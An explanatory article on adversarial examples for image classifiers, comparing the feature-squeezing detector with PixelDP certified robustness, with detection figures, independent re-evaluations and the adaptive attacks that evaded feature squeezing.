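# Feature squeezing and certified robustness from differential privacy: two defences against adversarial examples

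## What are adversarial examples, and what do these two defences promise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but when a faint computed pattern was added to a copy, it labelled the copy a gibbon with high confidence.

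Feature squeezing and PixelDP are two defences against adversarial examples. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed a detector that coarsens the input and raises an alarm if the model's output then changes a lot. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proposed PixelDP, which adds calibrated random noise inside the model. The noise limits how far any small change to the input can move the output, according to a result from the theory of data privacy. Both groups worked with images, mostly from standard collections: MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

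### Classifiers and how attackers fool them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Each number takes one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

The classifier is a function from that list, x, to one score per possible label:

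y(x) = (y₁(x), y₂(x), …, y_K(x))

Every score lies between 0 and 1 and the K scores sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted label f(x) is the one with the highest score. If a model with three labels gives cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05, it predicts cat. An attacker only has to get the dog score above the cat score to change the prediction, for example by moving the scores to 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05.

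Formally, the attacker starts from an input x that the model classifies correctly and adds a perturbation α, a list of changes as long as x itself. The attack succeeds if

f(x + α) ≠ f(x), with the size of α at most r

The cap r on the distance between the two inputs stands in for whether a person would still see a panda. Researchers settled for this limit because, as Xu and colleagues point out, human perception is hard to model or test.

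That definition describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, for example to make a car classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs. White-box access makes attacks cheap because the attacker can reuse the machinery of training. Training computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The attacker computes how the error responds to a small change in each *input value*, and adjusts the input to increase it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

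α = r · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the error on the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input. The attack moves every value by exactly r, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. Xu and colleagues used it on an undefended CIFAR-10 model from 2017 and changed the label of 85 of 100 test images. It took 0.02 seconds per image and moved no value by more than about four levels out of 255. An iterated version of the attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs they tried, and the largest change was about one level.

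Hiding a model from attackers gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer. An input computed to fool one model can also fool another.

### Measuring the size of a change

The meaning of the cap r depends on how the perturbation is measured, and four measures are in common use. L0 counts the values that changed (it is not strictly a norm, though it is usually treated as one). L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest absolute change.

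Take a CIFAR-10 picture and change one colour value by 26 levels. On the 0–1 scale that is 26/255, or about 0.1, and with only one value changed L1, L2 and L-infinity all agree. They come apart once the change spreads out:

| Change to a 32 × 32 colour picture | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 26 levels | 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Four values by 13 levels each | 4 | 0.204 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
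| All 3,072 values by 8 levels each | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

Figures in different norms are therefore not comparable. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, allows the change to the whole picture but not the change of 26 levels to a single value. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows only the single-value change. A defence that works at "r = 0.1" could be impressive or close to useless, depending on the norm.

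The norms also correspond loosely to different physical attacks. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, so it is small in L0. A shift in lighting changes every pixel a little, so it is small in L-infinity. Lecuyer and colleagues consider attacks that spread small changes over many pixels generally more powerful, because they can easily stay invisible to people. None of these norms captures how small a change like rotation looks. Rotating a picture by a few degrees barely changes its appearance, but can change a large share of the pixel values by a lot.

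### How vulnerable are image classifiers today?

Image classifiers are still quite vulnerable to adversarial examples, even when researchers have trained them specifically to resist. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model there classifies 93.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the best model drops from 78.80% to 62.12%. In both cases the attacker can make the model misclassify roughly one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so a stronger model may exist, but *Adversarial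 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four ImageNet classifiers selected for their robustness, which scored 71.0–79.7% on clean images and 42.2–62.3% under AutoAttack. Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Across the four benchmark settings in *VanillaBench*, they trailed the best undefended model by between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points on average.

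### Attackers who know about the defence

A static attacker doesn't know that the model has a defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Much of the disagreement over whether a defence works results from which kind of attacker its inventors tested it against.

A static attacker stops searching once the model's label changes. The attacker doesn't try to get past a detector, so the resulting input does so only by luck. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the search and looks for an input that the model mislabels *and* the detector lets through. This search is harder and takes longer, but a high score against static attacks doesn't indicate how much harder it is.

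Xu and colleagues ran both tests on their MNIST detector. It caught 98% of the successful static examples. Warren He and colleagues had designed an adaptive attack for an earlier version of the defence, and this attack beat the detector on 68% of untargeted attempts when there was no limit on how far pixels could move. When Xu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the attack's success fell to 1%. That 1% is the result for one attack, and a better one could raise it.

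Randomness in a defence raises a similar problem. Noise makes the gradient vary from one run to the next, and an ordinary attack may fail for that reason alone. Lecuyer and colleagues note that such a failure would only mean that adversarial examples had become harder to find. To strengthen the attack on their own model, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws of the noise at every step.

### Where the two defences came from

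By 2018, published defences had a poor record. Wiyatno and colleagues recount how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, then the state of the art, within a year. That defence trains a model on the softened outputs of an earlier one. Other researchers got round several defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations soon after the acceptance decisions, having found that these defences obscured the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarial training held up better, but it at least doubled the computation needed for training. Xu and colleagues wanted a defence that needed little computation, left the model unchanged and could be combined with other defences, so they chose to detect adversarial examples. Lecuyer and colleagues wanted to escape the cycle of attack and repair, so they looked for a proof of robustness.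 Certified defences already existed, but researchers had only managed to run them on small networks. Lecuyer and colleagues meant their defence, PixelDP, to scale to a network the size of Google's Inception, trained on ImageNet.

### What a detector promises

A detector rejects suspicious inputs without recovering their correct labels, and rejection is often enough. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input. They also suggest that the operator of an online classifier could notice a client's failed attempts and cut that client off before one succeeds. This matters most in areas like malware, where the attacker may need only one file to get through.

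Two numbers measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags; Xu and colleagues usually count only the successful ones, which changed the model's answer. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The operator picks a threshold, and moving it improves one number but worsens the other.

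Even a low false positive rate matters, because most inputs are harmless. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected about 85% of successful static adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of about 5%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were adversarial, the detector would catch about 85 of them but also flag around 5,000 harmless images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be adversarial. For this reason, Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false positives near 5% rather than simply maximising overall accuracy.

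Feature squeezing's promise is empirical. It rests on tests against eleven attacks, and an operator has to judge how far it carries over to attacks that weren't tested.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof about one prediction. For a given input x and size r, it establishes that

f(x + α) = f(x) for every α of size at most r

The certified radius of that prediction is the largest r for which the proof holds. The guarantee covers any attack within the stated norm and size, including attacks nobody has invented yet and attacks by someone who knows about the defence. A PixelDP certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates its scores from a finite number of noisy runs. The operator can make that chance as small as they like by using more runs.

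Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0, and misclassifies the fifth with a radius of 0.20. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.1 is 40%, because only the first two images meet both conditions. The fifth has a large enough radius but doesn't count because it is misclassified. At radius 0, certified accuracy is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy.

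If a model scores 62% under AutoAttack, its accuracy against the best possible attack within the same limit is at most 62%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because no attack within the radius can push accuracy on those test inputs below it. The gap between the two bounds can be wide, and the cause may be either a loose proof or a weak attack.

An application can also use the certificates one at a time, acting only on predictions with a large enough radius and passing the rest to a person. However, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input. An attacker who pushes a picture far enough into the wrong class may produce an adversarial example that also receives a certificate. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that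 returns the same label, with the same score of 0.75, for every input, so that all its predictions are certified although most are wrong.

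## How does feature squeezing detect an adversarial input?

Feature squeezing runs a model on an input and on simplified copies of it, and rejects the input if the outputs differ too much. Each copy comes from a squeezer, a fixed operation that removes detail, such as rounding the pixel values or smoothing the picture. A person can still recognise a car after either operation, and a good classifier usually can too. An adversarial perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, so removing detail tends to break it, and the detector measures the change in output as the model returns to its answer for the unaltered image.

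Xu and colleagues observed that image formats allow far more distinct inputs than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. A squeezer merges many of those inputs into one. For example, reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 4 cuts the number of colours a pixel can take from about 16.7 million to 4,096, yet the squeezed picture is hard to tell from the original by eye.

The procedure has five steps:

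1. Run the model on the input x and keep its output y(x).
2. Apply each squeezer to x and run the same model on each squeezed copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its output and y(x).
4. Take the largest of these sums as the detection score.
5. Reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, return the model's answer.

The detectors for colour images use three squeezers, so each picture needs four runs of the model instead of one.

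### Rounding pixel values

The first squeezer reduces the number of levels that a pixel value can take. To keep i bits of a value v on the 0–1 scale, it multiplies by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides back:

q(v) = round(v · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

At 4 bits, a pixel can take 16 values, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale: 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. A pixel at 100 rounds to 102, the nearest of these values. If an attacker raises it to 108, it still rounds to 102, so rounding removes the change. But if a pixel starts at 108 and the attacker raises it to 116, the rounded value goes from 102 to 119, so rounding increases the change from 8 to 17.

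Whether rounding to 4 bits removes a change depends on the pixel's original value. A change of 2 levels crosses a rounding boundary for 2 in every 17 starting values, and a change of 8 levels does so for 8 in every 17. Each change that crosses a boundary grows to 17 levels, so the average change over the whole picture stays about the same if the pixel values are evenly spread. Rounding therefore removes the change from most slightly altered pixels and enlarges it in the rest. This can destroy a pattern that an attacker has tuned pixel by pixel, but it doesn't reliably weaken a strong one.

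MNIST is a much easier case, because most pixels in its digits are nearly black or nearly white. The digits stay readable when each pixel is reduced to one bit, with values below 0.5 becoming 0 and values above 0.5 becoming 1. A pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can then move by 0.3 in either direction without changing the rounded image.

Rounding does very little against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. If an attacker moves a pixel from 20 to 200, rounding to 4 bits gives 17 and 204, so the change is about as large as before.

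### Smoothing

Median smoothing deals with those isolated large changes by sliding a small window across the picture and replacing each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2 × 2 window has two middle values, so Xu and colleagues take the larger. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 30, 32 and 35, and an attacker has turned the fourth white, at 255. The middle values are 32 and 35, so the result is 35 and the white dot disappears. If the attacker had also whitened the pixel with value 35, the middle values would be 32 and 255, and the result would be white. In a 3 × 3 window, the attacker has to change five of the nine pixels to control the median, but the larger window also blurs more of the real picture.

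The median filter is less suited to small changes to every pixel. If all the pixels in a window rise by 8 levels, their median also rises by 8 levels. The filter only helps where the changes differ from one pixel to the next.

The third squeezer, non-local smoothing, replaces each small patch of the picture with a weighted average of similar patches from a larger area around it. Random noise partly cancels in the average, while edges that recur in the similar patches stay sharp. Xu and colleagues label each version with three numbers, and the 13-3-2 version they use on CIFAR-10 searches a 13 × 13 area for patches of 3 × 3 pixels, with a filter strength of 2. They left this squeezer out on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

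Other squeezers are possible, and Xu and colleagues mention JPEG compression, which Alexey Kurakin and others had already tried. Even at very low image quality, the compression undid at most 30% of the successful examples from a fast gradient sign attack that changed pixel values by up to 16 levels.

### The detection score

For one squeezed copy x′ of an input x, the score is the L1 distance between the two outputs:

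s(x, x′) = |y₁(x) − y₁(x′)| + |y₂(x) − y₂(x′)| + … + |y_K(x) − y_K(x′)|

Suppose a model with the labels cat, dog and fox gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for a picture and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for its squeezed copy. The differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which add up to a score of 1.5. The score can range from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the model puts all its probability on one label before squeezing and all of it on another afterwards. The score is twice the probability that moved between labels.

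With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest score:

s_joint(x) = max(s(x, x′), s(x, x″), …)

If the other two squeezers gave 0.3 and 0.9 for the same picture, the joint score would still be 1.5. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected different squeezers to undo different attacks, and an operator doesn't know in advance which attack will be used. The drawback is that a legitimate picture's joint score comes from whichever squeezer did the most damage.

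A low score only shows that the model's output is stable under squeezing. If the model still classifies an adversarial example as a dog with the same high confidence after each of the three squeezers, the score will be close to 0 and the detector won't flag it.

### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images. They compute each image's joint score and choose a threshold that no more than 5% of the images exceed. This step needs no adversarial examples, so it takes little compute and the threshold isn't fitted to particular attacks. The choice of squeezers did depend on attacks, though. They tried several combinations and reported the one that detected the most adversarial examples on each dataset, which probably inflates the results a little.

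The resulting thresholds differ widely between datasets. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, because squeezing hardly affects the model's output on a legitimate digit. If squeezing shifts 0.002 of probability from one label to another, the input scores 0.004 and the detector flags it, even though the predicted label is the same. The threshold is 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. Squeezing a CIFAR-10 image can therefore change the model's output from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), and with it the predicted label, without the detector flagging the image, because the score is only 0.6.

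A squeezer that is too aggressive requires a threshold so high that few adversarial examples exceed it. With 1-bit rounding alone on CIFAR-10, the threshold must be 1.9997 to keep false positives near 5%, and the detector then catches only 1.3% of successful adversarial examples.

An unreliable model also causes false positives. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used 2 × 2 median smoothing alone on a CIFAR-10 model that was only 78.3% accurate. They chose the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy on a mix of legitimate and adversarial images. The detector caught 95.27% of the adversarial examples but also flagged 20.27% of the legitimate images, which they attributed to the model's unstable predictions on legitimate images. On MNIST, with a 99.5% accurate model, the same method caught 99.33% of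 the adversarial examples with 1.73% false positives.

### How well did it work in the original tests?

In their main tests, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2018, Xu and colleagues used eleven static attacks. The three untargeted attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterated version (BIM), and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes. The other eight came from running four targeted attacks towards two targets each, the next label in the list and the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. Three of the four were Carlini and Wagner's attacks (CW), which search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, measured by the L0, L2 or L-infinity norm. The fourth, JSMA, repeatedly picks the most influential pixels and changes them a lot.

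The evaluation started from the first 100 test images that each model classified correctly. The models were a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The evaluation excluded DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more than the test machine's 64 GB of memory. This left ten attacks on MNIST and nine on ImageNet.

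The first test measured how often squeezing restores the correct label. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where a range covers the two targets:

| Squeezer | Legitimate | FGSM | BIM | CW L-infinity | CW L2 | CW L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5-bit rounding | 94.55% | 17% | 13% | 12–19% | 40–47% | 0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 69–74% | 84% | 7–10% |
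| 2 × 2 median | 89.29% | 38% | 56% | 84–86% | 83–87% | 85–88% |
| Non-local (11-3-4) | 91.18% | 27% | 46% | 80–84% | 84–88% | 11% |

Rounding and non-local smoothing fail against the L0 attack, as expected, and the median filter works well against it. But the median filter also does about as well as the others against the remaining attacks, so on colour images the squeezers are less specialised than the mechanism suggests. The specialisation is much clearer on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding restored every CW L-infinity example and none of the CW L0 examples, while a 3 × 3 median filter restored 43–46% of the L-infinity examples and 59–67% of the L0 examples.

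The first column shows how much squeezing reduces accuracy on clean images. The median filter lowers accuracy by about five and a half percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 69.70% to 65.40% on ImageNet. The detector returns the model's answer to the original picture, so users experience this loss only indirectly, as false alarms, or as missed attacks if the operator raises the threshold to compensate.

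The second test measured detection. Xu and colleagues mixed the adversarial examples with an equal number of legitimate images. They used half of the mixture to set the threshold and tested on the other half. The detector for MNIST combined 1-bit rounding with a 2 × 2 median filter. The other two detectors combined 5-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local smoothing.

| Successful examples detected | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
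|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW L-infinity | 100% | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| CW L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| CW L0 | 91.1–93.8% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7–88.5% | – |
| All attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

Each figure for a single attack is based on roughly 50 images or fewer, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The false positive rate on ImageNet was well above the 5% target. The detector flagged around 37 of the about 450 legitimate photographs in the test half, while the target allowed for 22.

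Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where the best single squeezer detected 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and adding the other two squeezers raised that by less than one percentage point.

The detectors also flagged 20–25% of the failed adversarial examples, so an operator would get some early warning of an attack.

The weak results on FGSM and BIM are more serious than they look from the overall detection rates. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 are versions of CW, which the detector catches almost every time. Its average detection rate on the other five is about 65%. FGSM is also by far the fastest attack; CW L-infinity takes over 10,000 times as long per CIFAR-10 image. FGSM fooled the model on 85 of every 100 images, and the detector missed about four in five of those. An attacker who did not know about feature squeezing would therefore have got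 roughly two-thirds of the images past both the model and the detector.

Xu and colleagues were surprised by this and suspected that the two older attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can undo. That explanation fits FGSM, whose changes on CIFAR-10 were the largest of the L-infinity attacks, but not BIM. BIM's changes were smaller on average than those of CW L-infinity in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, yet the detector caught only 55% of its examples.

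### What happened when other researchers tested it?

The most thorough independent test found much lower detection rates on colour images. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same models and attacks in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021). They used nearly the same squeezers as Xu and colleagues and set the false positive rate to about 5%. Averaged over the white-box attacks, feature squeezing detected 94.61% of successful examples on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes).

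A large part of the gap comes from stronger attacks. In the original tests, BIM changed CIFAR-10 pixels by about 2 levels. Aldahdooh and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels, the usual limit for that dataset, and the detection rate fell to 8.74%. At 16 levels it was 0.34%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a similar attack that starts from a random point near the image, was detected 8.2% of the time at 8 levels and 0.2% at 16. At 16 levels, the detector flagged both attacks far less often than it flagged ordinary images, for which the false positive rate was 5.07%.

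This pattern suggests that detection depends on how strongly the model predicts the wrong label. An iterated attack that is allowed a large perturbation keeps increasing the error after the label changes, until the wrong prediction is so strong that squeezing can't reverse it. The output then barely changes, so the score is low. CW looks for the smallest change that works, so a small disturbance is enough to reverse its effect.

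Three other results from the same tests fit this explanation. The detector caught around 30% of examples from FGSM, which takes a single step, whether that step was 8, 16 or 32 levels. When Aldahdooh and colleagues computed the 8-level BIM attack on a substitute model and transferred it, the detection rate rose from 8.74% to 54.16%, presumably because the attack fitted the model under test less closely. The detector caught 84.16% of examples from HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that ends close to the boundary between two labels.

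Squeezing also did poorly on attacks that don't resemble noise. Rounding and smoothing can't undo a rotation, and squeezing detected only 22.46% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that an attacker had shifted and rotated.

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing ranked sixth of the eight detectors by average white-box detection rate. The best detector, which fits a separate model of normal behaviour to each layer of the network, reached 78.65%, but with about twice as many false positives as feature squeezing. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes detectors like feature squeezing as lightweight and independent of the model, but reliant on the assumption that perturbations are fragile. BEYOND, a newer detector in that paper's comparison, adds nearly twelve times as many parameters as the classifier it protects, while feature squeezing adds none.

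Recent detectors often compare two readings of an input, as feature squeezing does, but use different readings. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) classifies each image twice from the same internal features, using one distance measure that responds to many small changes and another that responds to a few large ones. If the two labels disagree, the detector raises an alarm. Li and Shoukry prove that it must catch an attack under certain conditions on the features and the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 71% and 94%.

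*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) also uses rounding, but with uneven steps. The method scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to an adjacent prime, and a secret bit determines whether it rounds up or down. A value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it ends up as 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then looks for a mismatch between how an image relates to its neighbours in this rounded form and how it does in the network's own features.

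### Comparison with MagNet and adversarial training

Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen developed a similar detector, MagNet, at about the same time. MagNet also compares the model's output before and after filtering the input. Its filter is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce legitimate images, so the operator first has to train it on a dataset.

To make the comparison fair, Xu and colleagues adjusted feature squeezing's thresholds until both detectors had the same false positive rate, 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. MagNet detected 95.61% of successful examples on MNIST, against 78.75% for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10 feature squeezing did better, with 61.88% against 50.46%. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing detected more than MagNet on MNIST, where MagNet averaged 78.69%, but MagNet's false positive rate was only 0.2%, compared with 5.27% for feature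 squeezing. On CIFAR-10 MagNet detected only 10.11%. They tested only MagNet's detector, not the part that repairs images before classification.

Xu and colleagues also combined squeezing with adversarial training on MNIST, to classify images correctly rather than to detect attacks. They took a model trained against PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and attacked it with a limit of 0.4. Its accuracy was 14.84%. An ordinary model with a 1-bit filter in front scored 87.60%, and the adversarially trained model with the same filter scored 94.21%. The two defences can therefore be combined, but 1-bit rounding suits MNIST especially well, and no such filter is available for colour photographs.

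Xu and colleagues noted that the fourth-placed defence in a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference combined a 2 × 2 median filter with several models. The attackers knew neither the model nor the defence.

### How many alarms would be real?

Most alarms from this detector would be false when adversarial inputs are rare, as in the earlier example with one in a thousand. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

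share of alarms that are real = p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F)

If one input in a thousand is adversarial, only 1.7% of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms and 1.0% of the ImageNet detector's are real attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack, a false positive rate of 5% would keep this share under 2%.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, but it makes the detector miss more attacks. At the stricter CIFAR-10 threshold from the MagNet comparison, 4.6% of alarms would be real, and the detector would miss 38% of attacks. For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 84.53%, the detector could flag no more than about one legitimate picture in 1,200.

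Whether this false alarm rate is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If the user only has to take another photograph, an operator might accept 50 unnecessary requests per thousand pictures. The same rate would be much harder to accept if each alarm stopped a car.

The same calculation applies to newer detectors. *KoALA*'s 71% precision on Tiny-ImageNet isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% above, because it was measured on a test set with many attacks. If half the test images were adversarial, 71% precision and the 94% detection rate would imply false alarms on about 38% of the clean images.

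### Can it work outside image classification?

The same approach can apply to any input that can be simplified without changing its meaning. Xu and colleagues pointed to two examples from other researchers. Lowering a recording's sampling rate helps defend against adversarial voice commands, and correcting a message's spelling could protect a toxic-comment filter from deliberate misspellings. Neither example included a test of the full detector with its score and threshold.

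Feature squeezing has been less effective at detecting attacks on object detectors, which find and label several things in one scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to individual regions of a picture. They tested attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or made one appear, using either faint digital noise or simulated stickers. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attacked region scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Feature squeezing scored between 0.54 and 0.78, compared with at least 0.94 in the original tests on whole images.

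Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered stop signs, all of which the model misclassified. At a false positive rate of 5%, feature squeezing detected 3% of them, fewer than flagging inputs at random at the same rate would catch. Their own detector, which checks whether an object fits the rest of the scene, detected 89%. These squeezers are poorly suited to stickers, which have smooth patterns and cover many neighbouring pixels, so a median filter leaves them largely intact.

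Researchers have recently adapted the score to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words rather than producing one fixed list of label probabilities to compare. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) grades a model's answers against the correct ones before and after transforming the picture, and uses the change in grade as the score. This works for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but a deployed system doesn't have the correct answers, so it would need another way to measure how much two written answers differ.

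## Does feature squeezing hold against an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows about feature squeezing can usually get past it. Researchers disagree mainly about how much the attacker has to change the picture, and the amount differs between handwritten digits and colour photographs.

The attacker needs an input x′ that meets two conditions at once:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and s_joint(x′) ≤ T

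Here T is the detector's threshold. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to find a change that survives squeezing, because such a change keeps the score close to 0.

### Attacks on single squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, began by attacking the squeezers separately. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those that the model already misclassified, and searched for the x′ that minimised

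‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · P(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. P is a penalty that shrinks as the model's prediction moves towards a wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

The median filter barely hindered this search. Its output at each point is one of the original pixel values, so the attacker can still compute how a change to the input affects the model's error. This let He and colleagues build the filter into the model they were attacking.

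Rounding was harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded picture unchanged, which gives the search no direction to follow. To get around this, He and colleagues ran the search on the model without rounding. After every step, they checked whether the rounded version of the current picture also fooled the model. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful change for each image.

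| Squeezer | Dataset | Images fooled | Average L2 with squeezer | Average L2 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit rounding | MNIST | 100% | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| 2-bit rounding | MNIST | 99% | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| 2 × 2 median | MNIST | 100% | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 5 × 5 median | MNIST | 100% | 0.612 | 1.38 |
| 3-bit rounding | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.945 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.205 | 0.214 |

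The median filter gave no extra protection on CIFAR-10, and the 5 × 5 version made the digits easier to attack. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes. The attacker has to raise a black pixel by half the scale to flip it in the 1-bit copy of a digit, and a change with an L2 size of 3.86 is enough to do that to about 60 of the picture's 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a change with an L2 size of 0.945 comes to about 4 levels out of 255 if the attacker spreads it evenly over the picture, and He and colleagues judged changes of this size imperceptible.

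### The attack on the combined detector

To attack the combined detector, He and colleagues followed the gradients of two copies of the model, one run on the picture and one on its smoothed version. They left the rounded version out of the gradient and included it only when they computed the score. On MNIST, they kept examples that scored below 0.3076, the most accurate threshold in the version of the defence Xu and colleagues had published by then.

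The attack got past the detector on every image. On MNIST, with 1-bit rounding and a 2 × 2 median filter, the changes to the images had an average L2 size of 4.76, 23% larger than against rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, with 3-bit rounding and the same filter, the average was 0.601. Xu and colleagues hadn't published a threshold for CIFAR-10, but the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered ones. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also have flagged a large share of the unaltered images.

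Fooling the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took a smaller change than fooling 3-bit rounding alone (0.601 against 0.945), which is odd because a picture that passes the combined detector will almost always fool the model after rounding too. The search against rounding alone probably found changes that were larger than necessary. All these sizes are upper limits on what a better attack would need.

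He and colleagues concluded that the combination was at best marginally stronger than rounding alone. Combining three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 also helped little, raising the average L2 size only from 0.11 to 0.18. One likely reason is that examples built to evade one detector can also evade another. For one pair of the three detectors, 96% of the examples built to evade the first also evaded the second, though only 21% of those built for the second evaded the first.

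### The authors' reply

Xu and colleagues responded by running He and colleagues' code against their own final MNIST detector. In this test, mentioned earlier, the attack's success rate fell to 68% when any wrong label would do, 44% when the attacker wanted the next label in the list, and 24% when the attacker wanted the least likely label. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to a better model and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076.

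The stricter threshold makes the attacker's task harder on MNIST. The MNIST examples from He et al. had an average score of 0.209, so the final detector would probably have caught most of them.

This reply doesn't help on CIFAR-10, where the final threshold of 1.1402 leaves the attacker much more room. Xu and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on colour images because they had no version of the non-local smoothing filter that worked with the attack code.

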